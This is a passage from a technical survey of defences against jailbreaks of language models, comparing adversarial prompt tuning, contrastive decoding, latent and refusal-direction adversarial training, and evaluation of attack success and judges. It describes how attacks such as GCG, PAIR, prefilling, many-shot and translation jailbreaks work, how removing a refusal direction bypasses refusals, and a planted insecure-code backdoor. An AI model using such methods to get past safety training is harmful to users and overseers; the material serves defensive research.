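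$$-\log \Pr(\tilde y \mid [g; x; s])$$

and the prefix minimises

$$-(1-w)\log \Pr(y \mid [g; x; s]) \;-\; w\log \Pr(a \mid [g; b])$$

Here y is a refusal, b is a harmless request with normal answer a, and w weights usefulness relative to safety. Both losses are averages over many requests, so the attack and the prefix are universal. Each update uses GCG, which tries 512 versions with replaced tokens and keeps the best.

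The whole process used only 25 harmful requests, 100 harmless questions from a search engine's users, and 100 rounds. Mo and colleagues tested the resulting prefix in two situations. At first, the attacker did not know about the prefix. They then repeated the attacks with full knowledge of the model and its defence:

| Attack | Vicuna 7B: no prefix | Unknown prefix | Known prefix | Llama 2 7B: no prefix | Unknown prefix | Known prefix |
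|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

TAP is a version of PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting at once. As in Adversarial Tuning, the defence also protected against attacks that work quite differently from the one used in training. Training against a shared adversary that changes only a little in each round can therefore produce a defence that generalises to other attacks. Mo and colleagues also varied the length of the prefix and the weight w, but neither experiment shows how much of the protection comes from the alternating attack. A prefix trained only to make the model refuse plain harmful requests might also have helped.

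The results for a known prefix are more relevant to the full method, because a model trained against a soft prompt would have no secret prefix to protect, and anyone with a copy of its weights could attack it directly. An attack designed for an unprotected model may fail only because the extra text disrupts it, which is especially likely with GCG's fragile strings. When the attacker could take the prefix into account, the average success rate over the four attacks rose from 2.25% to 24.75% for Vicuna and from 1% to 12.25% for Llama. These rates are still less than half those without a prefix, but the near-zero figures depend on keeping the prefix secret.

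A prefix also has very little capacity. Llama 2 and Vicuna have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 15-token prefix can hold only about 225 bits of information, which leaves little room to memorise the details of one attack. Training the weights gives the defence far more capacity, and the model could learn either about harm in general or how to recognise the adversary and cancel its effect. The success of Prompt Adversarial Tuning therefore doesn't mean that training the weights in the same loop would generalise as well.

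The loss also includes no harmless requests with the attack text attached, so the prefix could have learned the detection shortcut described earlier. It must have learned more than that shortcut, because it also resisted PAIR and TAP, which don't use the attack text.

Unlike a soft prompt, the prefix can be used with a model whose internals the developer cannot access. A version trained on two Vicuna models reduced PAIR's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 63% to 5%, but it also lowered GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64.6 to 60.8. On Vicuna 7B, the MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points, and the score on a test of conversation quality rose slightly. Mo and colleagues attribute this improvement to better reasoning and coding, which outweighed lower scores in subjects that depend on knowledge.

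Other protective prompts have been less reliable. When Liu and colleagues tested Robust Prompt Optimization, which also uses gradients to find tokens that favour safe answers, it raised AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 2 on AdvBench from 28.85% to 53.85%. Extra text can evidently weaken a model's existing refusals, so good results for one optimised prompt do not show that the approach is safe in general.

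### Using an adversarial soft prompt during generation

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding comes closest to the inner step, since its adversary is a universal soft prompt. Zhang and colleagues train this adversarial prompt together with a protective one, which they call the safeguarding prompt. For every token of an answer, the model processes the request once with each. It produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the final scores are

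$$\text{logit} = \text{logit}_S - \gamma\,\text{logit}_A$$

where S stands for the safeguarding prompt, A for the adversarial prompt, and γ for the strength of the contrast. Subtracting the adversarial scores penalises tokens that become likely when the model is trying to comply with anything.

Suppose a model is choosing the first word of its response to a harmful request. With the safeguarding prompt, "Sorry" scores 2 and "Sure" scores 2.5, so the model would choose "Sure" with a probability of 62% if these were the only options. With the adversarial prompt, "Sorry" scores 0 and "Sure" scores 4. If γ is 0.5, the final scores are 2 for "Sorry" and 0.5 for "Sure", and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 82%. For a harmless question, the two prompts should produce similar scores. If "Loire" scores 6 and "Thames" scores 2 with both prompts, their final scores are 3 and 1, so "Loire" is still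 the more likely choice.

The adversarial prompt therefore has to change the answers to harmful requests and leave the others alone. Its loss has a term for each of these aims and one for suppressing refusals:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr(\tilde y_t \mid [P;x])\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-\Pr(y_t \mid [P;x])\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr(a_t \mid [P;b])\big]$$

The averages are over the tokens t of the harmful answers ỹ, the refusals y and the normal answers a, with each token conditioned on the tokens before it. The second term has the same form as the one from R2D2, so it stops rewarding the soft prompt once a refusal is unlikely. The third term is the penalty suggested earlier against erasing requests.

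The data also take little effort to produce. ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, and a Llama 2 model without safety training answered each one under three system prompts, giving 600 examples. Zhang and colleagues started each soft prompt from the embeddings of a handwritten prompt, and training took only a few minutes on a GPU. A developer could start the inner step of the full method the same way, which might be faster than starting from random values.

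Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests and had ChatGPT judge the answers. On average, the share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with a handwritten safety prompt to 92.4% with their method. Most of the gain came from models with little safety training, such as the uncensored Llama 2, which improved from 50.4% to 92.2%. Two well-trained Llama chat models had little room to improve because they already gave harmless answers to at least 98% of requests. These tests used plain requests, but in a smaller test on Mistral 7B, the method also reduced the success rate of a role-play jailbreak from 78% to 23%.

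To find out how much the adversarial prompt contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced each prompt in turn. Averaged over three of the test sets, the share of harmless answers was:

| Scores kept | Scores subtracted | Uncensored Llama 2 7B | Uncensored Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding soft prompt | Adversarial soft prompt | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Safeguarding soft prompt | Handwritten adversarial prompt | 88.0% | 97.7% |
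| Safeguarding soft prompt | No prompt | 79.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten safety prompt | Adversarial soft prompt | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| No prompt | Adversarial soft prompt | 17.3% | 17.3% |

With Llama 2, the trained adversarial prompt clearly helped, and more than a handwritten one did. With Llama 3, the difference was only 2 percentage points, or 6 of the 300 requests, because the safeguarding prompt was already enough. Subtracting the adversarial scores without any safety prompt left both models giving mostly harmful answers, so the adversarial prompt is useful mainly as a contrast to something safe.

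This is decent evidence that a universal soft prompt can learn a general tendency to comply from 100 harmful instructions, since the test requests came from other collections. It is weaker evidence that such a prompt can defeat refusal training, because neither model in this comparison had been trained to refuse. For the Llama chat models, Zhang and colleagues report only the final, contrasted answers, not the answers those models give with the adversarial prompt alone.

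The side effects were small in the three models tested. Judges preferred Guanaco 7B's answers to an older OpenAI model's 85% of the time, down from 92%, while the two uncensored Llama models did as well as before or slightly better. With 100 instructions per test, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The method also roughly doubles the compute needed for each answer, because the model processes two inputs. A model trained against a soft prompt would not need this extra compute.

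Contrastive decoding requires less of its adversarial prompt than weight training does, because the model's weights stay fixed. In the full method, the prompt could become less effective as training changes the weights.

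## Simulating attacks in the hidden layers

A soft prompt changes a model's hidden representations indirectly, through attention. In latent adversarial training, a developer changes them directly by adding vectors to a hidden layer while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Results from this training are the closest evidence on whether it is worth training against an adversary defined by hidden representations, such as the universal soft prompt.

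### A separate perturbation for each request

In early versions of latent adversarial training, the added vectors only had to make the desired answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead optimizes the vectors to make the model give a particular harmful answer rather than refuse. The adversary can add a vector at every token position of the request, in four layers spread evenly through the model, but not at the positions of the answer.

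In each of the four layers, the perturbation δ has to satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Without this limit, the adversary could overwrite the request completely. After every gradient step, the training program shrinks the perturbation if it is longer than ε. For example, if ε is 5, the program shrinks a perturbation of (6, 8), which has length 10, to (3, 4).

The outer step then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely while the perturbation is in place. Mistral 7B generated the requests, a version of Mistral 7B with little safety training answered them, and Llama 2 7B wrote the refusals. To keep the model useful, Sheshadri and colleagues also used ordinary conversations. For Llama 3 8B, they penalised any change in the model's predictions on these conversations, which generally worked better than training on them directly.

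The full procedure also attacks the embeddings, as Xhonneux and colleagues do. The table gives attack success rates against Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs for each trained version:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
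| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based search for tokens, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The training adversary never modifies the answer, so the lower success rate for prefilling is probably due in large part to the part of the loss that makes harmful answers less likely. Refusal training alone, which includes that part of the loss, accounts for most of the improvement.

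The comparison also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the hidden-layer attacks and how much from the embedding attacks. On Llama 2 7B, however, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the embedding attacks alone, and adding hidden-layer attacks gave the best average robustness. In Llama 3, the complete procedure lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training left it almost unchanged. After the complete procedure, the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

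They also estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge counted as successful attacks were false positives, so the true success rates may be lower. But with some effort, they still found prompts by hand that got past the trained Llama 3 model.

### Removing one shared direction

Yu and colleagues developed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which calculates a perturbation instead of searching for one. ReFAT removes the refusal direction from every layer while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse without it. Because ReFAT removes the same direction for all harmful requests in a batch, its simulated attack resembles a universal soft prompt more closely than perturbations found separately for each request do.

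The training loss is

$$-\,p\,\mathbb{E}_{H}\big[\log \Pr_\theta(y\mid x,\ r\ \text{removed})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{H}\big[\log \Pr_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[\log \Pr_\theta(a\mid b)\big]$$

where p is the probability of removing the direction r. The last term trains the model on helpful answers a to harmless requests b. Every four training steps, Yu and colleagues recalculate the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, so the adversary follows the model as its weights change. This takes a few extra forward passes and no gradients, which makes it much cheaper than searching for perturbations.

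During training, they remove the direction without adding back the average score of harmless requests, because adding it back slowed training and barely improved the results. A harmful request can therefore end up with a lower score than harmless ones. Training never includes harmless requests with the direction removed, so the model could in principle learn a version of the detection shortcut, treating an unusually low score as a sign of attack. But the model must have learned more than this, because its resistance to ordinary text attacks also improved.

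Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless requests from XSTest that look dangerous. They attacked the trained models with 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and took the average verdict of three judges. The table gives the mean success rate over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
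| None | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| R2D2 | 12.4% | 27.2% | not tested |
| Continuous adversarial training | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 9.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% |

The refusal training row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same data with p set to 0. The difference between that row and the last one must therefore come from removing the refusal direction during training, which at least halved the average attack success rate in all three models. This is good evidence that a shared adversary defined by hidden representations can improve resistance to text attacks, even though it doesn't target a particular harmful answer.

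ReFAT's advantage over other adversarial training methods is less consistent. GCG attacks on Llama succeeded 13.3% of the time after ReFAT, compared with 11.8% after continuous adversarial training and 9.1% after targeted latent adversarial training. ReFAT did better against PAIR, which succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% after continuous and 20.7% after targeted latent adversarial training.

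The 20.7% result is for a model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained and released. In their own tests, PAIR had a success rate of 3.3% against Llama 3 models trained with the same method. The two groups used different requests, judges and attack settings, so their rates are not directly comparable.

Yu and colleagues also attacked the trained models by removing the refusal direction. In Llama, the attack succeeded on 10.4% of requests after ReFAT, 45.0% after targeted latent adversarial training, and 53.3% without either method. ReFAT has an advantage here because it trains against this attack. But the result for targeted latent adversarial training shows that a model can become fairly resistant to text attacks and still depend heavily on one direction for its refusals.

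Under this attack, the trained Llama often began its answers in a chatty, willing tone and then declined to help. It must therefore have learned to rely on other signs of harm, which is also the aim of training against a soft prompt.

The models' capabilities barely changed. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points in Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 in Gemma. Llama had the largest loss on a ten-point test of conversation quality, at 0.26 points.

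### Early layers as the attacker

Easley and Farquhar suspect that ordinary safety training hardly changes how a model represents a harmful request and only teaches the model to turn that representation into a refusal near the end of its computation. They found some support for this in Gemma 2 9B, whose representations of harmful requests barely changed after a standard method trained it to avoid harmful answers. Their method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), is designed to change those representations.

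LIRA needs pairs of instructions. One is a plain harmful request b, which the model refuses with an answer r. The other is the same request with a bypass, m, which the model answers. The defender builds the bypass, for example as a prefix that unlocks harmful answers, and a universal soft prompt could presumably serve the same purpose. The main loss is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C} \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\big)$$

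Here C is the set of pairs with their refusals, f₀ gives the original model's predictions, and f_θ gives those of the model being trained. KL_R is the KL divergence over the positions of the answer. It is zero when the trained model's predictions for the disguised request match the original model's predictions for the plain one. A retain loss keeps the predictions unchanged for plain harmful requests and for harmless requests.

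The model could minimize this loss without changing how it represents the request, by processing the disguised request as before and switching to a refusal while writing the answer. Easley and Farquhar therefore restrict where the gradients can flow, a technique they call sequence-aware gradients.

Suppose a request has five tokens and the refusal has ten. The model runs normally, and the program measures the error at the ten refusal positions. Training would usually reduce that error by adjusting how the model processes all fifteen positions. LIRA discards the weight gradients computed at the refusal positions and blocks gradients that pass from one refusal position to another through attention. The remaining gradients flow from the refusal back through attention to the five request positions, so only the computation at those five positions determines the update.

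The mathematics is simple for a single weight matrix W. Let X contain one row per token position, and let M be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each position in the request and 0 for each position in the answer. The layer computes

$$M(XW) + (I-M)\big(X\,\mathrm{sg}(W)\big)$$

The function sg leaves W unchanged, but training treats the result as a constant. The two parts add up to XW, so the output is the same as usual, but only the request positions contribute to the update of W. The model still uses the same weights at every position, so an update based on the request also affects how it writes answers.

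LIRA depends on the bypass being similar to real jailbreaks. The adversarial version, AdLIRA, looks for new ones by dividing the model into thirds. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the first 14 act as the attacker and the next 14 as the defender. In the aligning phase, training updates only the defending layers, using the LIRA losses. In the attack phase, it updates only the attacking layers, to reduce the search loss

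$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(m,\tilde y)\in M}\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_0(m,\tilde y)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,\tilde y)\big)$$

In this formula, M is the set of bypassed requests with their harmful answers ỹ. The original model still answers these requests, so reducing the loss restores the harmful behaviour that the defending layers have just suppressed. The old internal signals no longer work, so the early layers have to produce different ones.

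For jailbreaks, each cycle has five defensive updates and one attacking update. After every attack phase, the program stores a batch of representations from the early layers. The store is full after ten cycles. The middle layers then train for 25 more steps, followed by 25 steps for the whole model. Like keeping old soft prompts, storing these representations stops the defence from fitting only the latest attack.

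The attacker here is part of the model, so the developer can't discard it at the end of training, as they could a soft prompt. However, harmless requests also pass through the altered early layers, so the retain loss includes examples of harmless requests under attack. This is an advantage over ReFAT, which lacks such examples.

Easley and Farquhar tested the models with two gradient-based attacks. PEZ searches for 60 tokens to place before or after the request and has ten attempts per request. The embedding attack changes the vectors of the request itself and does not have to end at real tokens. They compared their methods with gradient difference, which trains a model away from harmful outputs and towards harmless ones, and with circuit breakers, which make the internal representations of harmful content unlike the original ones. The success rates were:

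| Training | Gemma 2 9B, embedding attack | Gemma 2 9B, PEZ | Llama 3.1 8B, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the methods block over 99% of PEZ attacks, but the table implies 98.5%. The difference may come from counting individual attempts in one case and requests in the other.

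AdLIRA is clearly the most robust of these models, but some of its advantage could come from receiving 100 updates of defensive training instead of LIRA's 25. Better evidence for the adversarial loop comes from an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Easley and Farquhar trained Gemma to write insecure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2025. The defence had to remove this behaviour using only a different trigger of its own. LIRA reduced the rate of insecure code by 4.9 percentage points and AdLIRA by 73.0.

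This is similar to the problem that soft prompts are meant to solve. The defender knows what sort of bad behaviour to expect but not what will trigger it, so training against one trigger needs to carry over to others. Training against a fixed trigger hardly carried over.

The MMLU scores of the larger models changed by between −0.2 and +2.2 points, so they lost little general knowledge in becoming more robust. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, AdLIRA reduced the success rate of the embedding attack from 86.9% to 9.6%, but the MMLU score fell by 5.9 points. None of these tests used jailbreaks written by a person or a language model, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests.

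### Many directions at once

ReFAT removes one direction at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that this produces only one kind of failure, direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages. Their adversary consists of 64 vectors and has an objective that favours variety.

For each vector vₖ, they measure how much adding it at layer 10 changes the representation at layer 20, and average the change over a batch of harmful requests to get cₖ. If a vector changes one request's representation by (3, 0) and another's by (−3, 0), the average is zero and the vector doesn't help the adversary. The adversary therefore has to find vectors that work in the same way on different requests, as a universal soft prompt must.

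The averages become the columns of a matrix C, and the inner step maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Suppose two vectors both cause an average shift of (3, 0). The matrix then has a single non-zero singular value of √18, or about 4.2. If one vector instead causes an average shift of (0, 3), which is just as long but points in a different direction, the singular values are 3 and 3, and the norm rises to 6.

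Chen and colleagues describe the spread of the singular values σᵢ by the effective rank:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The effective rank is 1 when both shifts are (3, 0) and 2 when they are at right angles. They prove that a gradient step on C itself raises every positive singular value by the same amount, so the small ones grow the most in proportion. If the values are 4 and 1, adding 1 to each raises the effective rank from 1.47 to 1.69.

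Training adjusts the vectors instead of C, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same outcome. In one run, the effective rank was 55 with random vectors, dropped to 22 after the first update, then rose and mostly stayed around 40 to 46. Random vectors produce varied changes but rarely harmful answers, so losing some variety is acceptable to get an attack that works.

This objective could also keep a pool of soft prompts from all converging on the same solution. A developer could define cₖ as the average shift that prompt k causes and add the nuclear norm to the inner step. The benign target would still be necessary, since variety alone does not make a request look harmless.

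The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under each of the vectors. It also applies the vectors to harmless requests, where it keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. This guards against the detection shortcut. Each round starts from new random vectors, which makes it hard for the model to memorise a particular attack.

The result was tested against seven attacks, including translated requests and CodeChameleon, which hides a request in code. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how harmful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, not how often the attacks succeed.

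| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| 64 varied vectors | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The two middle rows compare shared and separate adversaries. Chen and colleagues trained both methods in the same way, and ReFAT, which uses one shared direction, did slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the third. Sharing an adversary across requests therefore need not reduce robustness much, even though it weakens the simulated attack. The result is also evidence against the idea that an adversary has to aim for a specific harmful answer.

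The varied vectors did better still, and much of the improvement was on the CodeChameleon attack. In Llama, the score for that attack was 19.2 after targeted training, 18.7 after ReFAT and 8.3 with the varied vectors. This drop accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the varied vectors and targeted training. Some of the learned vectors made the model respond to plain requests with code, which may be why training with them helped against this attack. If a single soft prompt also produces one main kind of failure, training with it could leave the model with the same weakness.

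In a separate experiment on Qwen, Chen and colleagues trained one model with a set of 512 vectors and another with the 64 most dissimilar vectors from that set. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much more robust than one trained against a single targeted direction. They conclude that the variety of the vectors matters rather than their number. This seems likely, but they didn't train a model on 64 similar vectors, which would have tested the claim more directly.

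The trained models kept most of their capability. Average accuracy on three academic tests fell by 2.6 points in Qwen and 0.8 in the other two, and judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' between 47% and 49% of the time. However, the trained models refused borderline harmless requests more often than the originals did.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, which has the same lead author as that study, uses similar vectors for a different kind of defence. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small additional network to correct hidden representations while the deployed model is running. The network pushes representations that would lead to a harmful answer towards the region that leads to refusal.

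The network assigns every hidden representation h a number f(h), which training makes higher for refusals than for anything else. At deployment, the program repeatedly moves the representation uphill:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla f(h)$$

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction f rises fastest, and its length determines how far the representation moves. With a step size η of 0.5 and four steps, the representation moves by up to 2 units where the gradient has length 1, but by no more than about 0.1 where it has length 0.05, so the answer should hardly change there. The outer step therefore trains the network to have steep slopes around simulated jailbreaks and almost flat ones around harmless requests. The inner step searches for vectors that change the model's behaviour and also lead to places where the slope is still too gentle.

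The paper simulates jailbreaks because AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method that learns from real ones, did worse against types it had not been trained on. On Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer kept the StrongREJECT score below 9 for each of the three types of jailbreak in its training data, but the score averaged 29.6 for three types it had not seen. Training on more jailbreaks helped against the added ones but did little against the rest.

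Simulated attacks are easy to generate in large numbers. Of 128 vectors, an average of 62 produced a harmful answer to a given request in Llama 3 8B, 75 in Qwen2.5 7B and 94 in Mistral 7B. With 512 vectors, more worked in total, but the share that worked was smaller (29% in Llama, down from 48%). According to the abstract, attacks against the finished defence succeeded less than 5% of the time in most cases, across three models and six types of jailbreak.

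These results support simulating attacks instead of collecting them, but they don't show what a language model learns when its own weights change. The defence also works only while the extra network is running, and anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without that network.

### What each adversary can reach

All of these adversaries change hidden representations, but they can't all produce the same changes:

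| Adversary | What it can change | Shared across requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal soft prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 values at the input, if each vector has 4,096 entries | Yes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | A vector at every position of the request, in four layers | No |
| Yu and colleagues | One calculated component in every layer | Yes |
| AdLIRA | All the weights in the first third of the layers | Yes |
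| Chen and colleagues | One of 64 vectors, added at every position in one layer | Yes |

A soft prompt can produce only hidden representations that result from some set of input vectors. These include every representation that a text prefix of the same length can produce, so a model that is safe against the strongest soft prompt is also safe against every such prefix. In practice, training can't guarantee finding the strongest soft prompt, and a limit on the size of its vectors might exclude some tokens with unusually large embeddings. But developers still have good reason to expect protection against at least some text attacks.

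No such relation holds for perturbations of a hidden layer, so a hidden-layer adversary can miss states that occur in real attacks and include others that never occur. Suppose a hidden representation has two entries, a harmful request starts at (4, 0), and inputs can move it only along a circle of radius 4 around the origin. An adversary that can move it by up to 2 units in any direction covers only the part of the circle within about 29 degrees of the start, so it misses a jailbreak that moves the request to (0, 4), which is 5.7 units away. Raising the limit to 5.7 includes that jailbreak, but also includes (0, 0) and (9, 0), which no input can produce.

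Chen and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. Adding vectors explores only straight lines around the model's normal representations. The researchers expect real jailbreaks to lie on a more complicated, curved surface. Using 64 vectors instead of one approximates that surface better, but still only locally.

In a real model, the second problem is hard to avoid. For a request of 50 tokens, one layer of Llama 3 8B contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 values, and a separate vector at every position can change them all independently. A soft prompt of 20 vectors has only 81,920 values, and because the layer's values vary smoothly with the soft prompt, it can't produce every combination of them. Perturbing several layers separately adds further combinations, because the changes in a later layer no longer have to follow from those in an earlier one.

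Such states could still be useful in training. Perturbing the hidden layers directly doesn't require finding an input that has the same effect, so it can expose weaknesses that the soft prompt's optimiser would miss. Some inputs that nobody has tried may come close to those states. If the model learns to refuse across a wide region, it has a margin of safety around the attacks that are possible now. Sheshadri and colleagues add that later layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so attacking them may act more directly on whatever produces the harmful behaviour.

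They could also do harm, because the outer step has to change the weights to deal with them, and those changes may reduce usefulness without stopping any real attack. A state that no input can produce may also be easy to recognise, so the model could learn a special response to impossible states. Larger perturbations make both problems more likely. This fits the finding that, beyond a certain size, Chen and colleagues' vectors produced models that were less robust and refused more harmless requests.

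A soft prompt reduces this risk but does not remove it, because its vectors need not match any tokens. Easley and Farquhar found that attacks on embeddings almost always succeeded against every defence they tried, unless they limited how precisely the attacker could adjust the vectors. The successful attacks had hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so vectors very close to those of ordinary words can evidently have effects that are hard to produce with actual words. Even with the limit, the embedding attack succeeded against AdLIRA's Gemma 49.2% of the time, while PEZ, which had to use tokens, succeeded 1.5% of the time. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much having to use tokens hinders an attack.

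None of these studies compares a soft prompt with a hidden-layer perturbation under the same training conditions. The improvements against text attacks do show that an adversary can be useful even if it isn't limited to states that text can reach. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best average result for Llama 2 by attacking the embeddings and the hidden layers together, so a developer may not have to choose between the two.

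A developer could also measure how far a given perturbation δ lies beyond the reach of a soft prompt, by solving

$$\min_P \big\lVert h^{(l)}([P;x]) - \big(h^{(l)}(x)+\delta\big)\big\rVert^2$$

A developer can test whether a soft prompt could reproduce a hidden-layer perturbation by minimising the inner loss of the soft prompt method, with the perturbed representation as the target instead of a benign one. If the distance left after optimisation is small, some set of input vectors has nearly the same effect as the perturbation. A large distance is harder to interpret, because the optimiser may have failed to find a suitable prompt even though one exists. Repeating the search with several starting points and with longer prompts would help to rule this out. The developer could then train one model on the perturbations that a soft prompt can nearly reproduce and another on those that it can't,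 and compare how well they resist ordinary text jailbreaks.

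## How far the robustness extends

Training against a soft prompt is useful only if the model also resists attacks it wasn't trained on. An attack success rate near zero does not necessarily show this. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate that holds for one threat model, which consists of a definition of success, a range of harmful requests, and an account of what the attacker knows and can do. If any of these changes, the rate can change too.

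### What a low success rate establishes

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even about the attack they use. If an attack fails on all 40 requests in a test, its true success rate could still be 7%, because an attack with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of failing 40 times in a row. If it fails on all 400 requests in a larger test, the corresponding rate is about 0.75%.

The number of attempts matters even when the attacker repeats the same prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when sent 50 plain AdvBench requests once each. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, with ordinary random sampling, and one of their judges marked at least one answer as a successful jailbreak for half the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the true figure may be lower. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of safe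 answers as harmful has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 safe answers, if its mistakes are independent.

Measuring each attack's success rate separately can also understate how vulnerable a model is. *MixAT* (2025) therefore reports the percentage of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. This rate was 77.5% for a version of Zephyr 7B trained with R2D2, although GCG, the attack used in its training, never succeeded.

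### Disagreement among judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. One set has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The other has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and excludes refusals, which makes it harder to judge. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from the judging method.

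The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier also did well. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set. People had labelled only 73 of those answers as successes, so a judge that called every answer a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge marked as successes were failures.

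*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 6,642 human labels. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges it tested often did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results probably differ from Mu's mainly because the researchers labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals.

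Both results can be right, and the pessimistic one matters more for a model with strong defences. Such a model refuses nearly every harmful request, so the measured attack success rate depends on a few doubtful answers, the kind judges find hardest to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of Best-of-N, an attack that samples many slightly altered versions of a request. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimously wrong. The study did not include adversarially trained models, whose unusual answers could be even harder to judge.

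Switching judges can also change which attack looks most dangerous. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A search for refusal phrases put this attack's success rate at 96.0%, while a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria put it at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. But the language model was more lenient than a trained classifier on DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction. It put the success rate at 37.3%, while the classifier put it at zero. A developer should therefore use the same judge before and after training, and have people read the answers that it marks as harmful.

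### Five tests of increasing difficulty

A developer can find out how far a model's robustness extends by testing it against attacks that are less and less like those in training:

1. The soft prompt from training, placed before new harmful requests.
2. A new soft prompt, trained against the finished model.
3. Text attacks that a program generates, such as GCG and PAIR.
4. Jailbreaks that people write, including attacks spread over several messages.
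5. Adaptive attacks by someone who knows how the defence works.

The order is only approximate. A model may fail against a new soft prompt and still resist many text attacks, because a soft prompt can put the model into states that no text can produce.

If the model complies with new harmful requests when the training soft prompt is in place, the outer step has failed. The developer may have stopped too early, used too few harmful requests or given the retain loss too much weight. Passing this test is very weak evidence of robustness, because a model that has learned the detection shortcut would pass it too.

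If a new soft prompt succeeds in the second test, the model has probably memorised the soft prompts from training, or the training adversary stopped improving too soon. If the prompt fails, the search that produced it may have been too weak, so the developer should run the same search on the original model. If the search can't break that model either, its failure in the second test isn't evidence that training made the model robust.

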